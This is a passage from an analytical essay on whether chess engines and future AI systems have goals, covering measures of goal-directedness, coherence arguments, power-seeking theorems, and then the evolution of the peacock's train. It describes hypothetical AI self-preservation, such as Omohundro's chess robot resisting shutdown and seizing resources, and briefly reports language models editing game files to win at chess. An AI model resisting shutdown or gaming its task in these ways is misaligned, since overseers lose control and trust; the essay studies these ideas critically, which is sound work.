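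The animal doesn't have to succeed every time. If it snaps at a piece of bark that looks like a fly, the situation still resembles ones in which snapping would bring food. A chess engine that loses its queen to a trap beyond its search depth makes the same sort of mistake.

Engines pass Bennett's test. Retreating the queen, blocking an attack with a pawn and giving the queen away share no pattern of squares or movements, but all tend to improve the result. The thermostat fails it because "switch on the heating when the strip bends this far" describes everything it does.

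Bennett's condition also helps to decide *what* a system wants. Suppose a monkey gives an alarm call and its companions climb a tree. The monkey might want them to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or merely to climb. Bennett would look for cases in which the call leads them to respond to the supposed leopard in some way other than climbing. Chess offers a similar test when an engine has to sacrifice its queen to win.

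### The case that the engine wants nothing

In a review on Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow rejects talk of computers wanting things. He starts from the Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows simple instructions to read and write symbols. He grants that such a simple machine can produce enormous complexity, and he cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can work out from a program's code what its output will be like. But he denies that this difficulty in predicting programs is a sign of desire. Treating computers as agents, he writes, "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". He worries more about people who misuse AI or trust it too much.

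Fortnow is right that being hard to predict doesn't prove a system wants anything, since the weather is hard to predict too. But Bennett's test requires more than that, and a system can pass it while obeying instructions at every step. Rice's theorem also gives Fortnow little support. If there is no general way to work out a program's behaviour from its code, a description in terms of goals is even more useful where it works. One of Fortnow's readers asked whether human brains do anything other than computation. If they don't, then arguing that a system wants nothing because it only follows instructions would imply that people want nothing either.

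*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues in more detail that the engine shows none of the signs one would expect of something trying to win. After training, the engine gets no reward for winning, and it doesn't know that the boards it receives come from one game. It doesn't protest at illegal moves or make any itself, and it doesn't frustrate human opponents or seek out extra games to win. The post adds that deeper networks and longer training wouldn't change this, because training never rewarded such behaviour, and any part of the network that dealt with the wider world would waste capacity that could be used for chess.

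Some items on this list matter little. People still want sweet food without further natural selection, so a want can persist without continued reward from the process that produced it. AlphaZero's input also included several earlier positions from the game, though this gave it no concept of an opponent or a room.

The author's argument about generalisation is much better. Many goals would produce the same legal chess moves, but only a few would also lead a system to threaten its opponent or guard its power supply if it could. Training on chess gives no reason to expect one of those few. The author therefore counts a system as goal-oriented only if some simple goal predicts its behaviour in the real world as well as on the board.

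A Human Progress essay discusses HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. The essay describes a chess program's goal as short-sighted and confined to one game, or even one move. No engine resists being switched off just before it delivers mate, even though "you can't checkmate if you're unplugged". A human goal, by contrast, persists across settings.

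*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, goes further. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities that its designers gave it to search. A plan to seize more computers lies outside that set, so the program could not pursue it "by definition". But the post accepts that a wider set would change matters. If someone taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent.

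With that concession, the author separates the question of whether a system steers at all from the question of how wide a range of situations it steers in, which the off-the-board objection tends to merge. A MIRI employee who worked on *The Problem* drew much the same distinction in reply to the LessWrong post. The employee argued that chess systems do pursue goals, but are safe because they have very few possible outputs, which people could list and check in advance. The employee had never heard anyone at MIRI suggest that enough optimisation would make a mere chess bot dangerous.

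This reply deals with the overturned board. A fair test of wanting has to give the system some information about the obstacle and some action that could get round it. A chess engine gets no information about its plug and has no move that protects it. Its passivity when unplugged is therefore poor evidence about whether it steers, just as we can't judge whether a goalkeeper wants to keep the ball out by his failure to stop a shot in another stadium.

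The reply doesn't answer the argument about generalisation. If engineers gave AlphaZero a camera and an extra output that locked the power switch, nothing in its past training would make it use them. It might ignore the new output or trigger it at random. So it is accurate to say that an engine wants to win on the board, but we can't predict from this what it would do with powers it has never had.

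### Omohundro's chess robot

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a forecast of that kind in a conference talk in March 2008. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicts that unless its designers are very careful, even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He reasons that the robot plays no more chess once it is switched off, so any action that allows this scores very badly by the robot's own standard. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he writes that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument, although audience members had stood up red in the face to object.

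Omohundro's robot differs from a chess engine in three ways. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to achieve its goal, and he assumes it can predict their effects. The robot therefore needs a goal that reaches beyond the current position, such as winning as many games as possible from now on. It also needs a model of the world in which a person turning it off leads to fewer games. Finally, it needs some way to stop that person, such as an arm, a network connection or the ability to talk people out of it.

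AlphaZero doesn't try to avoid being switched off. It can output only chess moves, it has no information about its hardware, and each training game was scored only on its own result. Even with a camera and an arm, a system that acted only to win its current game would have no reason to resist being switched off afterwards. A program that can edit files on the computer running the game can do more than choose moves, and some language models have used such access to win at chess.

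It also matters what the goal is. Omohundro notes that a chess robot will probably keep a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing and increase the number directly.

The *Human Progress* essay proposes avoiding the problem by making goals conditional, so that a system pursues a task only while it is running and subject to further instructions. Designers might also set its reward to zero if it ever resisted shutdown. Omohundro's argument gives little reason to expect resistance from a system that really had this conditional goal. But rewarding a system for accepting shutdown doesn't guarantee that it acquires the goal, for the same reason that rewarding a chatbot for pleasing users doesn't guarantee that it will want to help them.

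### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to replace arguments about the word "want" with calculations. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a contest between two kinds of description. A *device* description lists what the system does in response to each input. An *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. An observer who starts out undecided can compare them with Bayes' rule:

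P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Here *A* is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions taken together, and *D* is its probability under the device descriptions taken together. Simpler descriptions can start with more weight.

A falling stone counts as a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case, since both descriptions are about equally short. They also discuss the network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. The network played well even without search. Describing it as a device would require a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line.

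To test the method, they moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle might be an agent heading for any of the balloons, or a device reacting only to its last move and whatever was in the cell ahead. The device description still allows about 10¹⁴ different sets of fixed reactions. The calculation classed some paths as the work of a device and others as that of an agent.

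Whether a system is better described as an agent or a device depends on the observer's resources. A program that calculates what an agent would do is a device, so an observer with unlimited computing power could describe any agent as a device with only limited added complexity. Agent descriptions have a clear advantage only for observers with limited computing power, such as Dennett's chess player.

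*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a different test, in which an agent is roughly a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it concerns function rather than experience. A queen was worth fewer pawns after DeepMind retrained AlphaZero with pawns that could move sideways, so AlphaZero together with its training seems to qualify. It is less clear whether a finished network does, because its search could follow the new rules but its evaluations would still reflect the old ones.

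Writers disagree about whether the training should count. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo contrast a definition that takes a system's creation into account with their own, which depends only on the finished machine. Bennett would presumably agree with them. He argued that people attributed wants to animals for centuries before anyone had heard of evolution, so the attribution can't depend on how the animal came about.

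MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree instead of a yes or no. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, captures how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among *n* options, it is

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(choice)] + ln *n*

The model π_β gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × expected success). With β at zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the better option more reliably. The observer uses whichever β best fits the system's behaviour, so a clumsy system can still count as pursuing a goal. In the researchers' example, a mouse can go left or right to look for cheese. It scores ln 2, or about 0.69, if it always goes towards the cheese, and 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time.

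We can use the same calculation to compare two possible wants in a chess engine. Suppose the engine faces only two kinds of position, and in each it can keep its queen or give it up. In an *attack position* it wins by keeping the queen, and in a *mate position* it wins by giving the queen up. The engine always makes the winning choice.

If the observer assumes the engine wants to win, the model predicts every choice and the score is always 0.69. If the observer assumes the engine wants its queen, the model must assign the same probability to keeping the queen in both kinds of position. When nine positions in ten are attack positions, the best-fitting probability is 0.9 and the score is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2, or about 0.37.

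| Positions the observer sees | Score for "wants its queen" | Score for "wants to win" |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions only | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Nine attack positions to one mate position | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Equal numbers of each | 0 | 0.69 |

An observer who only saw the engine save its queen from attack could not tell whether it wanted to keep the queen or to win, however many games it played. Seeing it sacrifice the queen a few times would be enough to distinguish the two.

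The observer could also test whether the engine wants its power to stay on. Neither option affects the power, so the model predicts random choice whatever the value of β, and the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that no system scores above zero for a goal it can't influence. The engine's zero therefore reflects its lack of influence and can't show how it would behave if it could affect the power.

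On this measure, an engine that always chose the *losing* option would also score 0.69 for "wants to win", because its choices would be just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such systems a negative score, but keep the simpler version. Larger problems also allow higher scores. A single choice among 30 legal moves can score up to ln 30, or about 3.4, so a higher score in chess than in a two-way choice doesn't show that the chess player is more single-minded.

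*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The chess example depends on the observer, who picked the two candidate goals and the mix of positions. But 0.69 is the highest possible score for a choice between two options, so no mix of positions would make "wants its queen" describe this engine better than "wants to win".

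## Does success at hard tasks require behaviour that looks like wanting?

A strong chess player has to steer towards a win, but the board is small and the rules never change. Soares argued in 2023 that long, difficult tasks in the wider world require the same sort of behaviour. He was responding to people who thought language models had shown that an AI could be capable without wanting much. He pointed out that the systems of the time were also poor at long tasks, such as carrying out novel engineering projects or writing a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. He thought this weakness and their apparent lack of desires were more or less the same thing.

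Soares argues, much as MIRI does, that surprises keep disrupting long plans, so only a system that keeps returning to its target will reliably reach it. That persistence is a want in the behavioural sense. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

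Soares rightly calls the connection between success at hard tasks and wanting almost tautological. If wanting an outcome just means reaching it despite varied obstacles, then anything that does well at tasks full of obstacles has wants by definition. But the argument also depends on two claims that are not true by definition: that useful work is full of unforeseen obstacles, and that the machine will deal with them instead of the people using it.

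### Twenty places and thirty streets

Yudkowsky and Soares's example of two drivers, one with a memorised list of turns and one with a street map, shows why obstacles favour a planner. Suppose a town has 20 places joined by 30 two-way streets of equal length. A driver who memorises routes needs one from each place to each of the other 19, or 20 × 19 = 380 routes. A driver who plans needs only the 30 streets and a method for finding routes.

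One such method is to write 0 beside the starting point, 1 beside every place one street away, 2 beside every unnumbered place one street further on, and so on until the destination has a number. The driver then traces the route back from the destination, each time choosing a neighbouring place whose number is one lower. This always gives a shortest route, and the driver looks along each street at most twice, once from each end.

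Suppose that a street closes. If the average route uses three streets, one closure blocks about 38 of the 380 routes. The memoriser needs a backup for every street on every route, or about 1,140 more routes, to be ready for any single closure. Two streets could close together in 435 ways, and many of those would require further backups. The planner crosses the closed streets off the map and runs the same method again.

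The gap widens as the town grows. With 1,000 places and 1,500 streets, the memoriser needs 999,000 routes before anything closes.

A memoriser with enough storage could match the planner on every closure somebody had prepared it for, but it would need more storage and preparation than the planner. A neural network has limited storage and sees a limited number of examples, so training on enough different journeys should favour something like the map. If training covered only a few fixed journeys, the list would do just as well and might be easier to learn.

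### A theorem about maps

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a version of the claim that a capable agent needs a model of its world. They define a *world model* as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state. Their agent receives a goal, observes its world and chooses an action.

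They assume that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent sees all of it, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Their example is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. It doesn't matter how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

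Under these assumptions, an observer who knows which action the agent would choose for each goal can estimate any transition probability *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition has a probability of 0.5 and the agent's goals have 51 subgoals each, we can estimate that probability to within 0.1 from a perfect agent's choices. If the agent has half the best possible success rate, we can estimate it to within about 0.14. With 5,001 subgoals, a tenth of the best possible success rate is enough to estimate it to within about 0.03. An agent therefore can't be even moderately good at very long tasks unless its choices reflect accurate information about the world.

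The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a door opens 60% of the time when someone pushes it. The agent can aim for the door to open more than *k* times in 50 pushes, or for it to open *k* times or fewer. A perfect agent takes the first option while *k* is below 30 and switches to the second at 30. The observer can infer from the switch that the door opens about 30 times in 50.

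Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimises only for the next step need not have a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to worlds the agent can't fully observe, and to agents that handle a narrower range of goals.

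However, we can infer little about planning from the theorem, because it applies to the memoriser as well as the planner. The memoriser's 380 routes include the street joining each pair of neighbouring places, so anyone who read the whole list could draw the map, even if the driver never had. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent plans with it. They also start from an agent that pursues goals well and work out what information it must have, so their proof can't show that an agent needs goals to be competent.

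### Calculators, oracles and habits

Soares's argument applies to tasks whose obstacles nobody can list in advance. Multiplication is hard for people, but it has no such obstacles. A calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than any person, yet it doesn't look for another power source when its battery runs down.

A navigation app is a better counterexample. It searches for routes much as the planning driver does, and finds a new one when a street closes, but it doesn't try to get anyone to the address, which is left to the person at the wheel. Similarly, an AI could produce excellent plans and leave people to carry them out.

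People who doubt that this will last point out that the app works from a map somebody gave it, in a world with few surprises. A written plan for a harder task would have to cover every contingency. If each of ten steps could turn out in three ways, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences to prepare for. The AI could instead give one step at a time and wait for a report, but that is slow, and people who follow steps they don't understand add little control. Users will therefore have good reasons to let the AI act by itself. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, separates this prediction about what people will build from the question of whether a sufficiently capable AI must be an agent. He doesn't find it obvious that it must, but he thinks people will probably choose to make AI systems more agent-like.

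Some safety proposals rely on an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions. A common worry is that an oracle would choose self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast of a bank run that causes one. Training on a fixed record of past events doesn't reward picking answers for their effects, because no answer can change what has already happened. Training on live forecasts could reward it, if the answers reached people who might act on them.

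A large store of habits can produce some steering without planning. Imagine a driver who has memorised a table of 380 entries, which gives only the next turn for each combination of current place and destination. If the police divert the driver to the wrong corner, the driver looks up the new corner and carries on to the address. But if a street is closed, the table keeps sending the driver back to it, much as Fabre's wasps kept going back to inspect the burrow. So a system that recovers from one kind of obstacle may be unable to recover from another. Success at long tasks suggests wide-ranging steering only if the tasks involve many kinds of obstacle, including some that were absent from training.

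### Do consistent choices imply goals?

Some writers on AI risk have tried to infer goals from competence with a more mathematical argument. Imagine a trader who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny each time to swap a fruit for one they prefer. The trader starts with an apple, pays to swap it for a cherry, pays to swap the cherry for a banana, and pays again to get the apple back, ending up with the same fruit and three pence less.

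*Coherence arguments* generalise from losses like this. To maximise *expected utility*, an agent gives each outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. According to these arguments, an agent whose choices don't fit this pattern is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy, one that is never better than some available alternative and sometimes worse. Capable agents will avoid such losses, so they should behave as expected-utility maximisers and therefore, supposedly, pursue goals.

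The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the final step. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply having goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that the first premise is true because, whatever an agent does, some utility function rates that exact history above every other. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to that series of twitches and 0 to everything else. Even the fruit trader can be maximising utility, if it values trading in circles. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about Leonard Savage's classic theorem of this type, which may assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that chooses at random.

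The commenter accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) also defends a weaker link, a pressure towards goals instead of a logical guarantee. Training could supply such a pressure if it scores a system on later results, because it will then mark down a system that loses resources through circular trades, and a preference for such trades is unlikely to survive. That seems right, but the argument now depends on the assumption that training scores results. Shah himself worries that AI systems will become goal-directed, and denies only that coherence is enough to show it.

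In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks an earlier step in the argument. He says that writers on AI are often vague about which theorems they mean, and that no theorem proves what they need. The main problem is *completeness*, the assumption that an agent always either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them.

A traveller might be unable to choose between a week in Rome and a week in Oslo. Adding £10 to the Rome trip doesn't settle it, although the traveller would rather have Rome with the £10 than without. If the two trips had been equally good, the £10 would have decided it. No single scale of utilities fits these preferences. The traveller could end up £10 worse off by swapping Rome with £10 for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome without it. They can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already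 turned down.

*Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely, proves that it is false in general, and then considers variations. Thornley hopes to use the gap to design agents that have no preference about whether someone presses their shutdown button.

Coherence arguments therefore establish less than their users hoped. They give an agent that already cares about outcomes good reasons to avoid certain wasteful patterns of choice, but whether a trained system cares about outcomes in that sense depends on its training.

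### Would most goals favour power?

If a system does pursue goals, we may be able to predict some of them without knowing the rest. Survival, money and information help with almost any project, so agents with very different final wants may share instrumental ones, as in Omohundro's story of the chess robot. Philosophers and AI researchers call this *instrumental convergence*.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of this argument into mathematical form. Suppose that one action leads only to outcome A, while another lets the agent choose later between B and C. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes. A comes top in two and B or C in the other four, so the second action is the better choice for two thirds of randomly ranked goals. If the first action were shutdown and the second kept 99 outcomes open, the figure would be 99%.

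Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward that a perfect agent could go on to collect from it, taken over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V**(*s*) is the most reward obtainable from state *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that leads to one fixed outcome has power 1/2. A state that offers a lasting choice between two outcomes has power 2/3, because the better of two random numbers averages 2/3.

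The theorems cover agents that choose perfectly in a finite world that they can fully observe. They also require the part of the world with more options to contain a copy of the part with fewer. "Most" means that if you reassign any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting versions favour the action with more options as favour the other.

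"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, most reward functions favour avoiding a state with no exit, such as shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though hardly any resemble the game's real scoring. The paper only conjectures that such agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense.

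A trained network isn't a perfect agent, and Turner has become a sharp critic of his own result. He now says that the paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as what a trained system tries to maximise, and he has added disclaimers to it. He also thinks focusing on perfect agents is a misleading way to think about alignment. In his view, the theorems are informative about systems that make decisions according to something they care about, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to. They don't show that training produces such a system. He and Prasad Tadepalli later proved that the result doesn't require perfect choice. It is enough that changing the goal redirects the behaviour, which also happens with some clumsy or partly random decision-makers.

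There is still a case for studying perfect agents, because some training methods provably approach perfect choice if they run for long enough. Anyone who expects a design to be safe only because training stops before that point should explain why stopping there makes it safe. But a proof about the limit is weak evidence of what any particular network has learned by the end of its training.

### Random goals and real ones

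Other critics question how far a random goal would favour power. In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. He concludes that we shouldn't think Sia more likely than not to promote her own survival, improve her own mind or acquire resources. He does find that she would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving her desires and keeping more choices for later, but these biases may be tiny. Gallow counts any probability above an equal share as a bias, so if Sia had 1,000 options, a 0.2% chance of choosing a particular one would count.

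Gallow's calculation assumes that how much Sia likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes another. This is implausible, since agents tend to value similar worlds similarly. In the toy case, if B and C are two shades of paint on the same car, any sensible agent will rank them next to each other. That leaves four possible rankings, and A comes top in two of them, so the second action loses its advantage.

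Tarsney is more sympathetic. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one option widens that range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, an expected-utility maximiser with random goals is almost certain to take it. But real options usually involve trade-offs, and he proves that no notion of power can rank them all for agents whose goals we don't know.

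His proof uses a choice between two options, which we can work through with four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets the agent give one outcome a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest scores 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome scores 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option is more powerful depends on how easily the agent is satisfied.

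Tarsney adds that the prediction becomes much firmer if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would favour gaining such power unless the risks were high or the alternatives were already very good. In a world of many competing powers, like the present one, instrumental convergence may be of little use for prediction. More power for one agent also does not always mean less for others. He gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings.

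In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor.

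Thorstad also objects to counting goals. Suppose the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most versions of the reward function favour going there, so engineers could make AI systems safe by telling them about it. The natural reply is that an agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states no longer matters, and we can infer little about whether an agent would avoid shutdown from the fact that it is only one state.

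This is a strong objection to predictions that rest on counting. It doesn't apply to a system with a particular want that shutdown would frustrate, because that case needs no counting. Tarsney and Thorstad both stress that the theorems don't establish whether the goals of real systems are anything like random. Thorstad gives the example of his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. The opposite preference is equally simple, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had it. Developers choose training data and rewards with some care, so the resulting goals won't be a random sample of all possible goals, though they may still be the wrong ones.

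### Pursuing a task and having ends of one's own

In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the goal is an input, so the same agent will pursue a different goal if given one. The drivers in the example town also go to whatever address a passenger names, and they can be very persistent about getting there without caring which address it is.

Suppose, however, that one driver always wants to pass a certain bakery. When the bakery is on one of the shortest routes, that driver looks exactly like the others. But if passing it would mean a detour, or the passenger says to avoid that street, a driver who only wants to complete the journey goes another way, while the bakery driver has a reason to argue or to reach the bakery by a less obvious route. A similar test for an AI is to change its instructions halfway through a task and see whether it keeps working towards anything it should have dropped.

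The alarming part of Soares's argument applies to systems like the second driver. He says that once an AI is pursuing neither what its developers trained it to pursue nor what they asked for, their attempt to shut it down is another obstacle, which it is already good at getting round. But being good at overcoming obstacles doesn't determine what a system treats as an obstacle, and a system that wants to do what its users currently ask would treat "stop" as a new instruction.

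A system with no ends of its own could still do harm by taking its task too literally. Thorstad discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused on moral grounds. He suggests that models which understand people this well are much less likely to misread instructions so badly. That is a reasonable claim about understanding, but a model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do during a long task with real tools. A system that takes its task too literally is easier to correct than one with ends of its own, provided it accepts corrections as part of its task.

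Soares claims that capable systems will have ends that differ from both their training objective and their instructions, though he admits to arguing even less for this than for the link between long tasks and wanting. Like MIRI, he cites as evidence that humans came to want things other than reproductive success. Success at long tasks doesn't imply that an AI's wants will diverge from its training objective in the same way, so this part of his case depends on what selection has done to animals and on whether training resembles selection.

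## What does the peacock's train show about what selection produces?

A full-grown peacock measures more than two metres from his head to the end of his train. The train has about 250 long feathers, roughly 150 of which end in a coloured eyespot. The peahen is brown and has no train. Charles Darwin couldn't see how natural selection would produce anything so cumbersome, so he proposed *sexual selection*, which depends on differences in mating success. A peacock whose ornament makes him less likely to survive can still leave more offspring than plainer males if it attracts enough mates.

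*Is the peacock merely beautiful or also honest?* (Gadagkar, 2003) traces the dispute that followed. Darwin thought that males could win mates by fighting off rivals or by pleasing females. A train is no help in a fight, so he supposed that peahens found it beautiful. He had little evidence beyond the word of gamekeepers and a man at the London zoo. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, rejected Darwin's idea, and most biologists ignored it for almost a century.

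Selection produced both the train and the peahens' preference for it. The train is a trait and wants nothing. If anything here resembles wanting, it is the preference. In 33 matings that Marion Petrie and her colleagues observed at Whipsnade Park in England, no peahen mated with the first male that courted her, and peahens visited three males on average. *Experimental and natural changes in the peacock's (Pavo cristatus) train* (Petrie and Halliday, 1994) adds that peahens who can't at first get to the more successful males will mate again later. That persistence makes the preference a behavioural want.

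Retellings often confuse the train with the peahen's taste for it. The AI Frontiers summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, for instance, compares the strange preferences that an AI might acquire with the peacock's tail, but the peahen's taste is the better comparison because it is a preference. An extravagant trait doesn't prove that a taste for it exists. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* derives a similar runaway process for the signals that males use to threaten each other, with no female choice involved.

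### Fisher's runaway process

The geneticist Ronald Fisher tried to explain why peahens would prefer a train that harms its owner. He supposed that males with slightly longer trains were originally healthier. Peahens that preferred them had healthier chicks, so the preference spread. Once the preference was common, a long train also brought a male more mates, and this advantage could lengthen trains beyond what was best for survival.

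The preference grows too. A peahen with a strong preference tends to mate with a long-trained male, and their chicks inherit genes for both traits. Only the sons grow trains and only the daughters choose mates, but each sex carries both sets of genes. When long-trained sons father many chicks, they spread the genes for their mother's preference along with the genes for long trains. The stronger preference gives long trains a bigger advantage in the next generation, which spreads the preference further.

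When most peahens prefer long trains, a peahen who chose a short-trained male would have sons who survived well but struggled to find mates. Fisher expected trains to stop growing only when the deaths they caused cancelled out their advantage in attracting mates.

### Lande's model

Fisher never put this argument into mathematics. Lande (1981) did so in *Models of Speciation by Sexual Selection on Polygenic Traits*. His model covers species in which males contribute only genes and every surviving female mates, so a female's preference has no effect on how many offspring she has. Lande and Arnold (1985), in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, restate the model and give the equations for several kinds of preference.

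The simplest kind is open-ended, which means that longer is always better. Let *z* be the average train length, *t* the length that is best for survival, and *y* the average strength of the peahens' preference. Each extra unit of length multiplies a male's attractiveness to an average peahen by e^*y*, so if *y* is 0.1 it makes him about 10% more attractive. Survival falls away on either side of *t* along a bell-shaped curve, and *w* is the square of that curve's width. A large *w* means that survival depends only weakly on train length. The overall pressure on train length is then

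*D* = *y* − (*z* − *t*)/*w*

The first term is the peahens' pull towards longer trains and the second is the pull of survival back towards *t*. In each generation, the averages change by

change in *z* = ½*GD*

change in *y* = ½*BD*

*G* is the genetic variance of train length, a measure of how much males differ for inherited reasons. *B* is the genetic covariance between train and preference, a measure of how far genes for long trains and genes for strong preferences occur together. The halves appear because each characteristic shows in only one sex. Nothing selects for the preference itself, which changes only because its genes go along with those for the train. Putting the equations together gives

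change in *D* = ½*D*(*B* − *G*/*w*)

If *B* is smaller than *G*/*w*, the gap between the two closes and the train stabilises, but if *B* is larger, the gap widens and the train undergoes runaway evolution.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *G* is 1, *w* is 10, the average train is 2 units longer than is best for survival, and *y* is 0.3. The peahens' pull is 0.3 and the pull of survival is 0.2, so the gap between them, *D*, is 0.1. The average train grows by 0.05 units in the next generation, which increases the pull of survival by 0.005. If *B* is 0.05, the preference rises by only 0.0025, so the gap shrinks by 2.5%. If *B* is 0.2, the preference rises by 0.01, so the gap widens by 5% and, at that rate, doubles about every 14 generations.

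Even in the stable case, the train ends up longer than is best for survival. With *B* at 0.05, the process stops when the average train is 4 units too long and *y* has reached 0.4. A male with the average train starts out 82% as likely to survive as one with the best length, and ends up 45% as likely. In the runaway case, survival keeps getting worse, and Lande and Arnold point out that the population could die out. They suggest that a runaway might stop sooner if survival fell more steeply for extreme trains than it does under the bell curve, or if the choosiest females could no longer find a mate they liked.

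Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, think that the stable outcome is probably more common in nature than runaway because it needs less extreme genetic values. The kind of preference also matters. If each female prefers a particular length to anything longer or shorter, runaway requires *B* to be larger than *G*, rather than larger than a tenth of *G* as in the example. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* reports simulations with preferences of this kind, in which the genetic values never met Lande's condition. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West, in *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected* (2000), likewise concluded that open-ended preferences are especially prone to runaway.

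### How arbitrary can the preference be?

In Lande's model, the pulls balance whenever *y* equals (*z* − *t*)/*w*. Many combinations of train length and preference satisfy this, from short trains with indifferent peahens to long trains with peahens that strongly prefer them. Selection brings a stable population to one of these combinations but does not favour one over another, so chance can move the population between them.

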